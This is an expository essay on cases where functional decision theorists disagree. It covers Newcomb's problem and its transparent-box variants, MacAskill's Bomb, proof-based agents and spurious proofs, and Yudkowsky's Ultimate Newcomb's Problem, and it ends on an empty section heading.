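# Cases on which functional decision theorists disagree

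## The theory and the vocabulary these disputes use

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice for agents whose behaviour others can predict. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) state in *Functional Decision Theory* that an agent should ask which output of her own decision procedure would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that output, including other people's forecasts of it. Proponents agree about the standard puzzle, Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards anyone she expects to turn down a sure $1,000. They disagree when the agent has enough computing power to work out the prediction for itself. In the 2015 post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor*, such a program takes the extra $1,000 and misses the large prize, a case the post lists under the heading "Failure". A commenter replied that one could argue the program was right,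 since its formal system did not establish that the predictor's was consistent, but still found the program's reasoning worrisome.

Most of the disputants have worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, or write on the forum LessWrong and its offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), from 2010, preceded his functional decision theory (FDT). *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a 2009 LessWrong post by Wei Dai, proposed what became updateless decision theory (UDT), on which an agent follows the plan that looked best before she made her observations. According to another LessWrong post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, these theories are meant to do better than the standard theories when someone else can read the decider's code or otherwise predict her. The standard theories are causal decision theory (CDT), which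 recommends the act with the best effects, and evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act that would be the best news. In a broad sense, all proponents of TDT, UDT and FDT are functional decision theorists, because they evaluate the output of a decision function, whereas a causal theorist evaluates a physical act.

### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor, whose earlier predictions of this kind were right 99% of the time, put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only that box. She has since left. Many authors call the predictor Omega.

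A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, since nothing the agent does now can change what is in them. A functional decision theorist takes only one, because the choice and the prediction depend on the same function. The agent's brain computes a function from beliefs and goals to a choice, and a reliable predictor must have worked out the output of that same function, in a simulation, on paper or in her head. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two to working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it would be odd to imagine one showing something else while the sum stayed the same. They call this relation subjunctive dependence: when two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both depends on that function.

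So the agent compares two scenarios, one in which her decision function outputs "one box" and one in which it outputs "two boxes", and in each she lets the forecast vary with the output:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

She takes one box. She reasons that if she took both, her decision function would have had a different output, and the predictor, who is good at working out that output, would probably have left box B empty. She need not believe that any signal travels back in time to the predictor. She also doesn't change her mind when she notices that box B is almost certainly full because she is a one-boxer.

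### The formula

Yudkowsky and Soares put the rule in one line, their equation 4:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x) := \underset{a\in\mathcal{A}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}\big(V \mid \mathtt{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})=a)\big)$$

- $P$ is a probability distribution, the agent's beliefs about the world. It has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions as well as for physical events.
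- $G$ is a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, logically as well as causally.
- $x$ is what the agent has observed.
- $a$ is one action out of the set $\mathcal{A}$ of available actions, and "argmax" picks the action for which the quantity to its right is largest.
- $\mathbb{E}(V \mid \dots)$ is the expected value of $V$, the agent's utility, under the supposition that follows the bar.
- $\mathtt{do}$ is an operation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It sets one variable to a chosen value, recomputes whatever lies downstream of that variable in $G$, and leaves the rest alone.
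- $\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G},\underline{x})$, with the underlining, is a variable inside the agent's own model. It stands for the output of the very calculation she is performing. She can have a name for that output before she knows what it is.

In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from this last variable to the agent's act and to the prediction, and another runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. Setting the variable to "two boxes" therefore leaves box B empty in 99 cases out of 100. The causal theorist's formula has the same form, but the agent sets the variable for her physical act instead, and no arrow runs from that variable to the prediction.

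The less familiar difference is how the two theories treat the observation $x$. A causal decision theorist conditions on $x$, removing every possibility in which she would have seen something else, and then compares acts. In the FDT formula, $x$ appears only in the name of the variable to set. Suppose an FDT agent will see either a red card or a green card before she chooses. Her model contains one variable for what her procedure outputs on seeing red and another for what it outputs on seeing green. When she sees red, she intervenes on the first variable but keeps the green possibilities in $P$. If the dealer chose the card's colour by predicting her, then a world in which she responds differently to red may be a world in which she sees green. Yudkowsky and Soares accept outright that an agent should entertain the thought that, had her action been different, she might have observed something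 different. Most of the odd verdicts in the harder cases result from keeping the possibilities that the agent's observation rules out.

### Actions and policies

The formula selects an action for the observation at hand. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. With two cards and two buttons, there are four policies, such as "left on red, right on green". An agent who chooses policies ranks all four, adopts the best, and only then checks which button it assigns to the card in front of her.

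Choosing an action and choosing a policy can lead to different results. Suppose that two copies of one agent sit in separate rooms, one with a red card and one with a green card. Each can press a left or a right button, and both win a prize if and only if they press different buttons. If the copy with the red card is choosing an action, she must guess what her procedure does on green. With no basis for a guess, left and right look equally good to her, and if both copies break the tie by pressing left, both lose. An agent who compares policies considers the four ways to assign a button to each color and sees that two of them win. Both copies break the tie between those two in the same way, so they follow the same policy and press different buttons.

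Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer the policy version. They present the action version because it is simpler and because, as far as they can tell, the difference matters only in certain multi-agent dilemmas. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue for policies in general on the grounds that an agent who chooses policies can always imitate one who conditions on her observations, by adopting a policy of doing so, but not vice versa. They call the policy version "updateless" because the agent picks her plan before she updates on what she sees. Dai's 2009 proposal already omits explicit updating, though its procedure still selects an output for the particular input it has received.

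### Agents that search for proofs

The formula needs probabilities and a graph, and it is hard to say where either comes from. Several of the same researchers therefore study proof-based agents, which use neither. A proof-based agent is a program, A, that has the source code of its whole situation, U, including A's own code, and looks for proofs about what follows from its choices. Vladimir Slepnev and Vladimir Nesov developed the following procedure, which appears in Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). In it, S is a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers.

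1. If S proves that A does not take some action, take that action at once.
2. For each action, find a payoff such that S proves "if A takes this action, U yields this payoff". If some action has no such proof, give up.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

Slepnev writes Newcomb's problem as a short program that runs the agent A twice, once to fill the boxes and once to pay out. S proves from this program, without looking inside A, that one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and two-boxing yields $1,000, so A takes one box.

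The first step, though it looks perverse, guards against a problem with conditionals. In ordinary logic, "if P, then Q" is true whenever P is false. An agent that had proved that it would not one-box could therefore prove that one-boxing yields nothing, or 42 dollars, or anything else. It might then take both boxes because of that second proof, which would make it true that it does not one-box. Slepnev calls such conditionals "silly" and admits that he cannot say exactly what separates them from serious ones. With the first step in place, a proof that the agent will not one-box would cause it to one-box, so S would have proved a falsehood. If S proves only truths, no such proof exists, and S can attach only the correct payoffs to the two actions.

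For this to work, the agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops, and therefore whether a proof exists. An agent without one has to cut off its proof search at some arbitrary length, and its behaviour may depend on that length.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a variant that goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and acts on the first proof that some policy leads to the one being considered. It gives no recommendation where no proof exists, which is common when chance plays a part or when other agents are searching for proofs about the agent using it. It can also give wrong answers about other agents. For example, a program might always output "Low" in a situation where High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1. It is provable in arithmetic that the program never outputs Medium, so it is also provable that if the program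 outputs Medium, the outcome is worth 3. The search may then identify Medium as the program's best option. An agent that runs the search on itself avoids this error if arithmetic is consistent, because it would act on any such proof and make its conclusion false. Soares and Fallenstein are not reassured by this, and doubt that logical implication is the right way to say what would happen if an agent chose otherwise.

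### Uncertainty about mathematics

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a statement that calculation or proof could settle. For example, nobody has computed the digit of pi at position 10<sup>100</sup>. The definition of pi determines that digit, yet a sensible person who had to bet on it would give each of the ten possible digits a probability of one in ten. Standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assigns probability 1 to every logical truth. As Soares and Fallenstein point out, one can know the laws of logic and the full source code of a program and still not know what the program outputs. When they wrote, they knew of no satisfactory theory of such uncertainty. MIRI researchers later devised logical inductors, algorithms that assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve them as they run longer. Logical uncertainty also lets people bet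 on whether a far-off digit of pi is even or odd instead of tossing a coin. A digit used this way is called a "logical coin".

A logical counterfactual supposes something that could not be so. Someone who knows that a digit is 7 and asks what would follow if it were 4 is reasoning this way, while someone who is uncertain about the digit only allows that it may be either. An FDT agent uses a logical counterfactual whenever she considers an option that she will not take, because her decision function mathematically has only one output on a given input and she has to imagine that it has another.

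### Reflective consistency and fair problems

An agent is reflectively consistent if she has no wish to replace her way of deciding with a different one. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a causal decision theorist who lacks this consistency. She is about to be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy, in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Before the copying, she expects that both will defect if she remains a causal decision theorist, so she would rewrite herself to cooperate. If she can rewrite herself only after the copying, she declines, because she now regards the copy's choice as independent of hers. An agent whose preferences stay the same can therefore endorse her own procedure at one time and not at another, depending on what has happened or become known by then. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT is, as far as they know, reflectively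 stable, but they limit the claim to fair problems.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs about it are accurate and how she fares depends only on her behaviour in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor responds only to a forecast of the agent's act, however the agent arrives at it. A problem is unfair if a mind reader pays $1,000,000 to followers of EDT, or to people who would two-box on some other occasion. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they have been unable to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival theory.

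The significance of that report depends on what "fair" means, and they concede that they cannot yet define it precisely. Their example is a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The rules refer only to actions, yet the FDT agent always loses while followers of other theories may win, so the game intuitively seems rigged against her. Without a formal criterion, a proponent of FDT can always dismiss an awkward case as unfair. In the discussion under Slepnev's post, a participant uses the word differently, counting a problem as fair when there are easy proofs of what each action leads to. By that standard, the agent who can simulate its predictor already faces a slightly unfair problem.

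### The missing account of logical dependence

The formula depends on the graph $G$, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as given. They would prefer a more general rule, in which the agent supposes any mathematical sentence to be true and works out what else would change, but they do not know how to define such an operation. Given $G$, they can use Pearl's operation instead. Pearl also worked out how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but in 2017 nobody had done the same for logical arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and they leave open whether Pearl's framework can accommodate a solution. In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, an edited exchange with an anonymous correspondent, Soares again says that researchers know how to respect logical dependence in many simple cases but have no general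 method.

Soares and Fallenstein show that the graph is easy to draw only in simple cases. An exact copy of the agent is easy to connect to her if both run the same visible code, but the copy may be written in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. One opponent may do what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise, and another may work from a rough model of her without ever referring to her code. The graph should have some arrow from the agent's decision function to each of these, but there is no rule for drawing it. Their shorter paper, *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, presents the graph and the proof search as two attempts at the same missing theory.

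The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who writes from outside this circle, doubts that the problem has to be this hard. He suggests that instead of supposing a mathematical falsehood, the agent could suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option. Such agents could exist, so she would not be supposing anything impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares reject a similar idea, in which the agent imagines using a different decision function. They argue that the predictor has studied the function she actually uses, so she would still have to imagine the predictor forecasting something that function does not output. This objection less clearly defeats Schwarz's version, because a reliable predictor who had met a different agent would have studied that agent instead.

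Functional decision theory does not yet include a rule for drawing the graph of a problem, so whoever analyses the problem has to rely on judgement. Everybody draws the same arrows in Newcomb's problem. But when two functional decision theorists disagree about a single arrow, they can apply the same formula and reach opposite recommendations, and neither can use the theory to show that the other's graph is wrong.

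## When the agent can see or infer the prediction

In the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, the agent doesn't know what the predictor forecast. She could learn it in two ways. If box B is transparent, she can see whether the million is there, and so what the predictor expected. Or, if she knows well enough how she makes decisions, she can work out what she is going to do and infer that a good predictor predicted it. FDT requires her in the first case to give weight to possibilities that she can see are not actual, and in the second to suppose that she does something she knows she won't do.

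### Two transparent boxes

The transparent version of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss comes from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave behind the $1,000 in box A if it saw that both boxes were full. The agent now sees two full boxes.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An evidential decision theorist does too, although she would take only box B if she couldn't see inside it. Once she knows that the box is full, her choice gives her no further evidence about its contents.

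An FDT agent leaves the $1,000. She compares what would happen if her procedure output "leave it" on seeing a full box with what would happen if it output "take it", and she includes the possibility that box B is empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, and let *q* be the probability that the agent takes both boxes when she finds box B empty.

- If her procedure outputs "one box" on seeing a full box, she finds the million 99% of the time. Otherwise she finds an empty box and gets $1,000 with probability *q*. Her expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000*q* = $990,000 + $10*q*.
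- If it outputs "two boxes", she finds the million only when the predictor errs. Her expected winnings are 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000*q* = $10,010 + $990*q*.

The first sum is larger by at least $979,010, whatever *q* is. The best value of *q* is 1, since this predictor ignores what the agent would do with an empty box. So the agent leaves the $1,000 if she sees the million and takes it if she doesn't. When she sees a full box, she reasons that if she were to take both boxes, she would probably be seeing an empty one.

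Yudkowsky and Soares grant that this seems strange, and they defend it by comparing it to Parfit's hitchhiker. In that problem, a driver finds the agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if the driver expects her to pay $1,000 on arrival. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing more by paying. Many philosophers think she should pay, yet they would take both transparent boxes, although the two problems have the same structure if the rescue is worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that philosophers treat the problems differently because of the image of dying in the desert and the moral debt to the driver.

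They also argue from what rival theorists would do if they knew about the problem in advance. Both causal and evidential theorists would bind themselves to leave the $1,000, and an evidential theorist would even pay for a blindfold. On the figures above, she can expect $990,000 if she cannot see into box B and $11,000 if she can, so the blindfold is worth up to $979,000 to her.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz isn't persuaded by the comparison of winnings. Whatever an agent sees in box B, she leaves with $1,000 more if she takes both boxes. FDT agents do better only if one also counts the fact that they find the box full more often. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent might sensibly count this, but he doesn't think it makes leaving the $1,000 rational for an agent who already sees the million.

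### What exactly the predictor predicts

In Schwarz's statement of the problem, the predictor fills box B if she has predicted that the participant will take one box. This rule is enough to specify the problem when box B is opaque, but when it is transparent, the participant's choice may depend on whether she sees that it is full. Either prediction will come true if she takes only box B when it is full and both boxes when it is empty, and neither will if she does the reverse.

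A complete statement of the problem has to specify which response the predictor forecasts. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013) distinguishes Drescher's rule from a "perverse" one, which requires the agent to be willing to leave the $1,000 even when she sees that the million is missing. The table below gives the agent's expected winnings, before she looks, for each of her four policies under three rules. The forecast is right 99% of the time in each case.

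| Agent's policy | Predictor fills B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 on seeing B full | …on seeing B empty | …whatever she sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take only B | $990,000 | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| Only B if it is full, both if it is empty | $990,010 | $10,990 | $10,990 |
| Both if B is full, only B if it is empty | $10,010 | $990,990 | $10,010 |
| Always take both | $11,000 | $11,000 | $11,000 |

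Under the second rule, the best policy is to take both boxes if the million is there and to leave the $1,000 if it isn't, the opposite of the advice under Drescher's rule. An agent who follows this policy will leave with nothing in one game out of a hundred. FDT's advice to leave the $1,000 beside a full box therefore applies to one particular predictor, not to transparent boxes in general.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post defends leaving the $1,000 beside an empty box. He imagines a predictor who reverses her usual rule at random once in 10,000 games, and supposes he is in one of those games. He gives up $1,000 in that game, but the same disposition brings him $1 million in each of the other 9,999. He holds that an agent shouldn't optimise for a situation merely because somebody chose to ask about it.

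The third rule separates the two versions of FDT. An agent who compares whole policies always takes only box B, but an agent who chooses one action at a time may take both boxes. If she sees that box B is full and is certain that she would take both boxes if it were empty, her options are the second and fourth rows of the table, and she takes both to gain an expected $10. Similar reasoning about the empty box then leads her to take both there too, as she was certain she would. She makes this mistake only if the probability she gives to taking both when box B is empty exceeds about 99.999%. Still, Yudkowsky and Soares thought that the choice between actions and policies mattered only in certain dilemmas with several agents, and this case has just one agent and a predictor.

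The trap exists because she varies her output on one observation while holding her output on another fixed. The calculation for Drescher's rule does this too, since *q* has the same value in both sums. Schwarz asks whether this is legitimate. He sees no rule for deciding whether a mathematical function's output on one input stays the same when we suppose that its output on another is different. An agent who compares policies avoids the question in this problem because she supposes both outputs at once.

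The verdict of the original timeless decision theory is harder to state, because an agent who follows it updates on what she sees. If seeing the million makes her permanently rule out every possibility in which box B is empty, then taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, and she agrees with the causal theorist. But she might use the observation only to revise her opinion of the predictor's accuracy, then suppose a decision and recompute everything that depends on it. Provided that she expected to leave the $1,000, she concludes from the full box that the predictor was right about her. If she then supposes that she takes both, she calculates that box B would be empty, so she leaves the $1,000. Pearl's usual method for counterfactuals works in this second way. Knowing that a theory updates is therefore not enough to determine its answer here. The answer also depends on whether the observation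 is held fixed when the agent supposes a decision, and in FDT it isn't.

### A prediction that is visibly wrong

The agent in front of two full boxes gives up $1,000 out of $1,001,000. In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), an agent who acts on the same reasoning dies. She must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, which will burn her slowly to death if she takes that box. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to predict her choice and put a bomb in Left if and only if the prediction was Right. The predictor erred only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying that the prediction was Right and the bomb is therefore in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so she has no reputation to protect.

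According to MacAskill, FDT recommends Left. If the agent's procedure output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, there would be no bomb, and she would save $100. He thinks this recommendation violates a basic constraint on any decision theory, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: a decision-maker who is certain of the state of the world and of what each action will bring her should choose the action that brings her the most.

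MacAskill doesn't say how much the agent would pay to avoid burning to death, but the comparison between policies depends on it. A policy of taking Left even on seeing a bomb leads to death with a probability of 10<sup>-24</sup>, while a policy of taking Right costs $100 almost every time. The first policy is better, judged before the prediction, unless the agent would pay more than about 10<sup>26</sup> dollars to avoid that death. An FDT agent who puts no finite price on her life would therefore take Right. One commenter observes that most people would refuse to press a button that paid $100 and carried a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death. He suspects that the example relies on a general difficulty with tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes, and suggests replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. That change would remove much of the horror, but MacAskill's principle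 would still favour Right.

Several proponents accept taking Left. Abram Demski, in his comments on MacAskill's post, argues that one should judge a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that define the problem, before the agent learns which case she is in. He compares the objection that the agent can now see the bomb to the reasoning of a gambler who loses a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour and concludes that he was foolish to take it. Demski adds that a decision problem should always specify how agents come to be in it. In Bomb, a predictor puts them there, and it will almost never show a bomb to somebody who would take Left. If the predictor were infallible, such a person could never face the bomb, and asking what she should do there would be asking about an impossible situation.

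MacAskill objected that Demski's standard, which judges choices by the agent's prior beliefs, has absurd results. Suppose an agent expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but finds on tasting them that she prefers hummus. MacAskill argues that by her prior beliefs, she should still choose avocado. Demski replies that she should evaluate a policy, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" was the best policy even by her prior beliefs. She can therefore follow a plan made in advance and still use what she learns. Following the plan differs from ordinary updating only when something else, such as a prediction, depends on how she would respond to other observations she might have made.

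Another defender, who comments as Vaniver and worked at MIRI, describes a bet from which an agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs cannot profit. A good predictor stakes two dollars against each dollar of the agent's on a fair coin, but pays out only if she expects that the agent would pay after losing. An agent who would pay can expect to gain 50 cents per dollar staked. An agent who obeys Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, so the predictor doesn't pay when that agent wins. Vaniver nevertheless concedes that moving from considering an action's effects to considering everything that depends on the decision needs a justification, and that the case for it has been less compelling than he would like.

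Others point out that the hitchhiker who pays in the city also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. MacAskill can accept the comparison, since he distinguishes the right act from the right kind of person to be. He suggests assessing both by their causal effects. On this view, it may be best to become a person who pays, even though paying is the wrong act when the time comes. Demski finds this unstable. He holds that the best procedure should lead to the best policy and the best policy to the best act, and that causal theorists who would choose to install a different procedure in themselves have conceded something. I don't expect either to persuade the other with Bomb, because they agree about every probability in it and disagree about whether the agent should still give weight to cases she knows did not occur.

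### Whether the agent might be the simulation

MacAskill's predictor simulates the agent, and several commenters ask what the simulated agent sees. If she sees no bomb, she will take Left, since it is free. An agent who does see a bomb can then conclude that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and UDT recommends Right, as common sense does. Another commenter notes that the original wording is circular, because the predictor can't forecast the agent's choice without knowing whether she will read a note about a bomb, and that depends on the forecast. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) removes both difficulties by making the boxes transparent and having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. The post still has FDT recommending Left. This version of Bomb resembles the second rule in the table above, under which the agent gives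 something up exactly when she sees that the prediction has gone against her.

If the simulated agent does see a bomb, a real agent who sees one cannot tell whether she is the simulation. Some proponents use this to defend taking Left. One commenter on MacAskill's post argues that she is almost certainly the simulation, so she should take Left and spare the real person the $100. But the odds he relies on depend on her choice. If she is disposed to take Left, her simulated self sees a bomb every time and her real self almost never does. If she is disposed to take Right, both see one, and she has no reason to think she is more likely to be the simulation than the real agent. The argument may reassure somebody who already takes Left, but it gives little independent reason to do so.

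The same commenter would take Right if the predictor had made her forecast without a simulation and the agent knew the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot easily accept this distinction, because they treat a forecast worked out on paper like one made by simulation. Another participant suggests removing the distinction by assuming that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious person is itself conscious, so that the agent could always be the predictor's model. The recommendation would then depend on a disputed claim about consciousness that the FDT formula does not need.

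Another commenter, otherwise sympathetic to UDT, thinks one version of MacAskill's objection succeeds. Suppose the agent is selfish, caring only about whoever she turns out to be. If she is the simulation, she will cease to exist as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left kills her. She should therefore take Right. UDT cannot represent her values, because its utility function ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". In effect, it makes her care about her copies. The commenter regards this as a problem for a theory of human choice, but not for the design of AI systems, which need not have such values.

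Someone replies that even this selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agrees, but says that she didn't bind herself, and that he knows of no argument against her choosing Right unless her kind of selfishness is mistaken. He concedes less than MacAskill wants, since his concession applies only if the agent might be simulated and doesn't care about the person outside.

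The simulation reply can also give a causal decision theorist a reason to leave the $1,000 when the boxes are transparent. If she thinks she may be the predictor's simulation, she should also think that leaving the $1,000 might cause the predictor to fill the real box. If she cares about the real person's winnings, she should leave it when the probability that she is simulated exceeds about one in a thousand. Unlike an FDT agent's verdict, however, hers depends on how the predictor works.

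*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT without relying on simulation. It assumes that the agent and the predictor depend on the same decision function, and derives one-boxing in Newcomb's problem from that. MacAskill doubts that anyone can say in general when two processes run the same function, but in Bomb he grants the dependence and still objects to FDT's recommendation. Defending the dependence alone therefore does not answer the objection from Guaranteed Payoffs.

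### Inferring the prediction from one's own procedure

If box B is opaque again, an agent who understands FDT can work out that she will take only that box. She also knows that the predictor can work this out, so she is 99% sure that the box contains the million. Under FDT, she should not hold that probability fixed when she compares her options. If she did, one box would be worth $990,000 and both would be worth $991,000, so she would take both for the extra $1,000.

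Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she shouldn't hold the 99% fixed while supposing a different output from the function it depends on. She still values taking both at $11,000, however sure she is that she won't do it. They compare this to supposing that Fermat's last theorem is false, in which case one would also expect elliptic curves, which mathematicians used to prove it, to have different properties.

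If the agent would give in to the temptation, her original premise that she will take only one box is false, and a predictor who can follow her reasoning will foresee that she will give in.

An evidential decision theorist handles self-knowledge less well. She compares actions by conditioning on each of them, and she cannot condition on an action to which she gives probability zero. If she is certain that she will take only box B, she takes only box B because she cannot evaluate any alternative, and the same is true if she is certain that she will take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares, following Wolfgang Spohn, observe that she can end up doing anything if her beliefs about her own action are extreme enough. In their starkest example, she can choose either $1 or $100, and she takes the $1 because she is certain that she will.

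Their own agent can evaluate the alternative because her graph shows what would change. Schwarz doubts that she is entitled to this. When mathematicians suppose something false for the sake of a proof, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If FDT in fact recommends one box, an agent who supposed in the same way that it recommends two could conclude that box B is empty, that it holds a million, and that it contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians comfortably reason about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. But those mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is false, while an agent who has worked out her own choice knows that the alternative is. Her problem is clearest when she reasons only by proof.

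### Spurious proofs and the diagonal rule

Consider a program that searches for proofs about its own payoffs in a fixed order. It uses the first payoff it can prove for each action, then takes the action with the higher proven payoff. It has no safeguard against proofs about its own behaviour. In Newcomb's problem, it might go wrong as follows.

1. It finds a proof that if it takes only box B, it gets nothing.
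2. It finds a proof that if it takes both boxes, it gets $1,000.
3. It compares the two figures and takes both boxes.

Both statements are true, but the first is true only because the program never takes only box B. Slepnev calls conditionals like this "silly", and researchers call a proof of one spurious.

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows how such a proof can exist even though it depends on a decision that the program hasn't made yet. The theorem states that if a system proves that a sentence is true if provable, it also proves the sentence. Let the sentence be "the program takes both boxes". If that sentence is provable, so is the claim "if the program takes only box B, it gets nothing", since anything follows from a false supposition. If the program's search reaches that claim before the genuine proof that taking only box B yields a million, the program will take both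 boxes, which makes the sentence true. Where the system can verify this reasoning, Löb's theorem supplies a proof that the program takes both boxes.

If the proof system proves only truths, the opposite failure that people sometimes fear cannot happen. In that failure, the program proves that it will take one box, derives that taking both would pay ten billion dollars, and takes both, which would make its first theorem false. If the program proves that it will take one box, any proof it uses about taking both must leave that choice in place, such as a spurious proof that taking both would lose $300. Spurious proofs therefore never overturn an action that the program has proved it will take, but they can support a bad action that it would otherwise have no reason to take.

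The safeguard, often called the diagonal rule, is the first step of Slepnev's procedure. When there are only two actions, it makes the program do the opposite of whatever it proves it will do. A proof that the program takes both boxes would now make it take only box B. Since provability no longer implies truth for that statement, Löb's theorem can't be used to prove it, and the program avoids the trap.

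The drawback is that the program must be unable to prove what it will choose before it chooses, though an observer with a stronger formal system may be able to. An FDT agent with a graph can be nearly certain of her choice and still evaluate the alternative, but only because she has been given a graph that already shows what depends on her choice.

The diagonal rule also restricts how a proof-based agent can use what it sees. Suppose that box B is transparent, the predictor is infallible and follows Drescher's rule, and the program adds "box B is full" to its axioms. The program can then prove that it takes only box B, since otherwise the box would be empty. Because of this proof, the diagonal rule makes it take both boxes, so the new axiom is false. An infallible predictor would therefore never show this program a full box. To do better, the program has to choose its response to seeing a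 full box without assuming that the box is full, as the FDT formula does.

### The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem

Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* combines the two ways of learning a prediction, because the agent can see the evidence but would have to do some arithmetic to interpret it. Box A again holds $1,000. Box B displays a number, 1033, and the agent receives $1,000,000 if that number is prime. The predictor, Omega, chooses a prime number when it predicts that she will take only box B, and a composite number when it predicts that she will take both. Separately, a lottery draws a number at random and pays her $2,000,000 if it is composite. Today the lottery has drawn the same number, 1033.

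The agent has played thousands of times before, so it isn't suspicious that the numbers match. Omega knew the lottery number, and its predictions are right 99.9% of the time, including on days when the numbers match. The agent has two minutes and no calculator, and a trolley will run her over if she tries to factor the number.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because the numbers have already been chosen and taking both adds $1,000 to her winnings. An evidential decision theorist also takes both, because doing so is strong evidence that 1033 is composite and that she has won the lottery. She expects $2,000,000 from taking both and $1,001,000 from taking only box B. In an email exchange published as *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021), Soares describes this as a rare problem in which those two theories agree with each other and disagree with FDT.

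An FDT agent takes only box B. Omega's choice of number depends on her decision, but the lottery's draw and the primality of 1033 do not. Leaving the lottery aside, she expects $999,000 from taking only box B and $2,000 from taking both. When she supposes that she takes both, she imagines that box B would probably display a different, composite number, not that 1033 would be composite.

At least two of the post's readers wrongly chose both boxes on the theory that they could thereby make the number composite, although one of them called the theory bizarre. They took the displayed number as given and supposed that their choice could change whether it was prime. An FDT agent instead holds the arithmetic fixed and lets the number she sees vary with her choice. The formula would recommend taking both boxes if one drew an arrow from the decision to the primality of 1033, so the verdict depends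 on leaving that arrow out.

Another reader checks the verdict by comparing two simple programs, ignoring Omega's rare errors. The first always takes only box B. The second takes both boxes if the numbers match and only box B otherwise. When the lottery draws a prime, each program wins $1,000,000. When it draws a composite number, the first program wins $3,000,000. The second wins the same amount if Omega shows it a prime, but only $2,001,000 if Omega shows it the lottery's number. The second program therefore never does better than the first and sometimes does $999,000 worse.

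This comparison assumes that the numbers match by chance. If somebody let the agent play only on days when they matched, always taking both boxes would be the better policy. A program that did so would play only on days with a composite number and win $2,001,000 each time, while a program that always took only box B would play only on days with a prime and win $1,000,000. One reader makes a similar point about a match that the thought experiment guarantees. This point supports Demski's demand that a problem's description include how agents get into it. Another reader doubts that Omega's number can be strictly independent of the lottery's, because Omega must take the lottery number into account to predict an agent whose choice depends on whether the two match.

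The number 1033 is prime, as a reader showed by ruling out every prime factor up to 31. An agent who knew this would know that Omega had almost certainly predicted one box, that the million was hers, and that she had lost the lottery. Her situation would be the same as if box B were transparent and full. The ban on factoring keeps her from making her choice depend on that knowledge. Without the ban, she could decide to take both boxes if the number was prime and only box B if it was composite, and neither prediction Omega could make would be correct. An agent able to run Omega's reasoning could also make the prediction wrong, even if box B displayed nothing.

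## Agent simulates predictor: when more computing power seems to hurt

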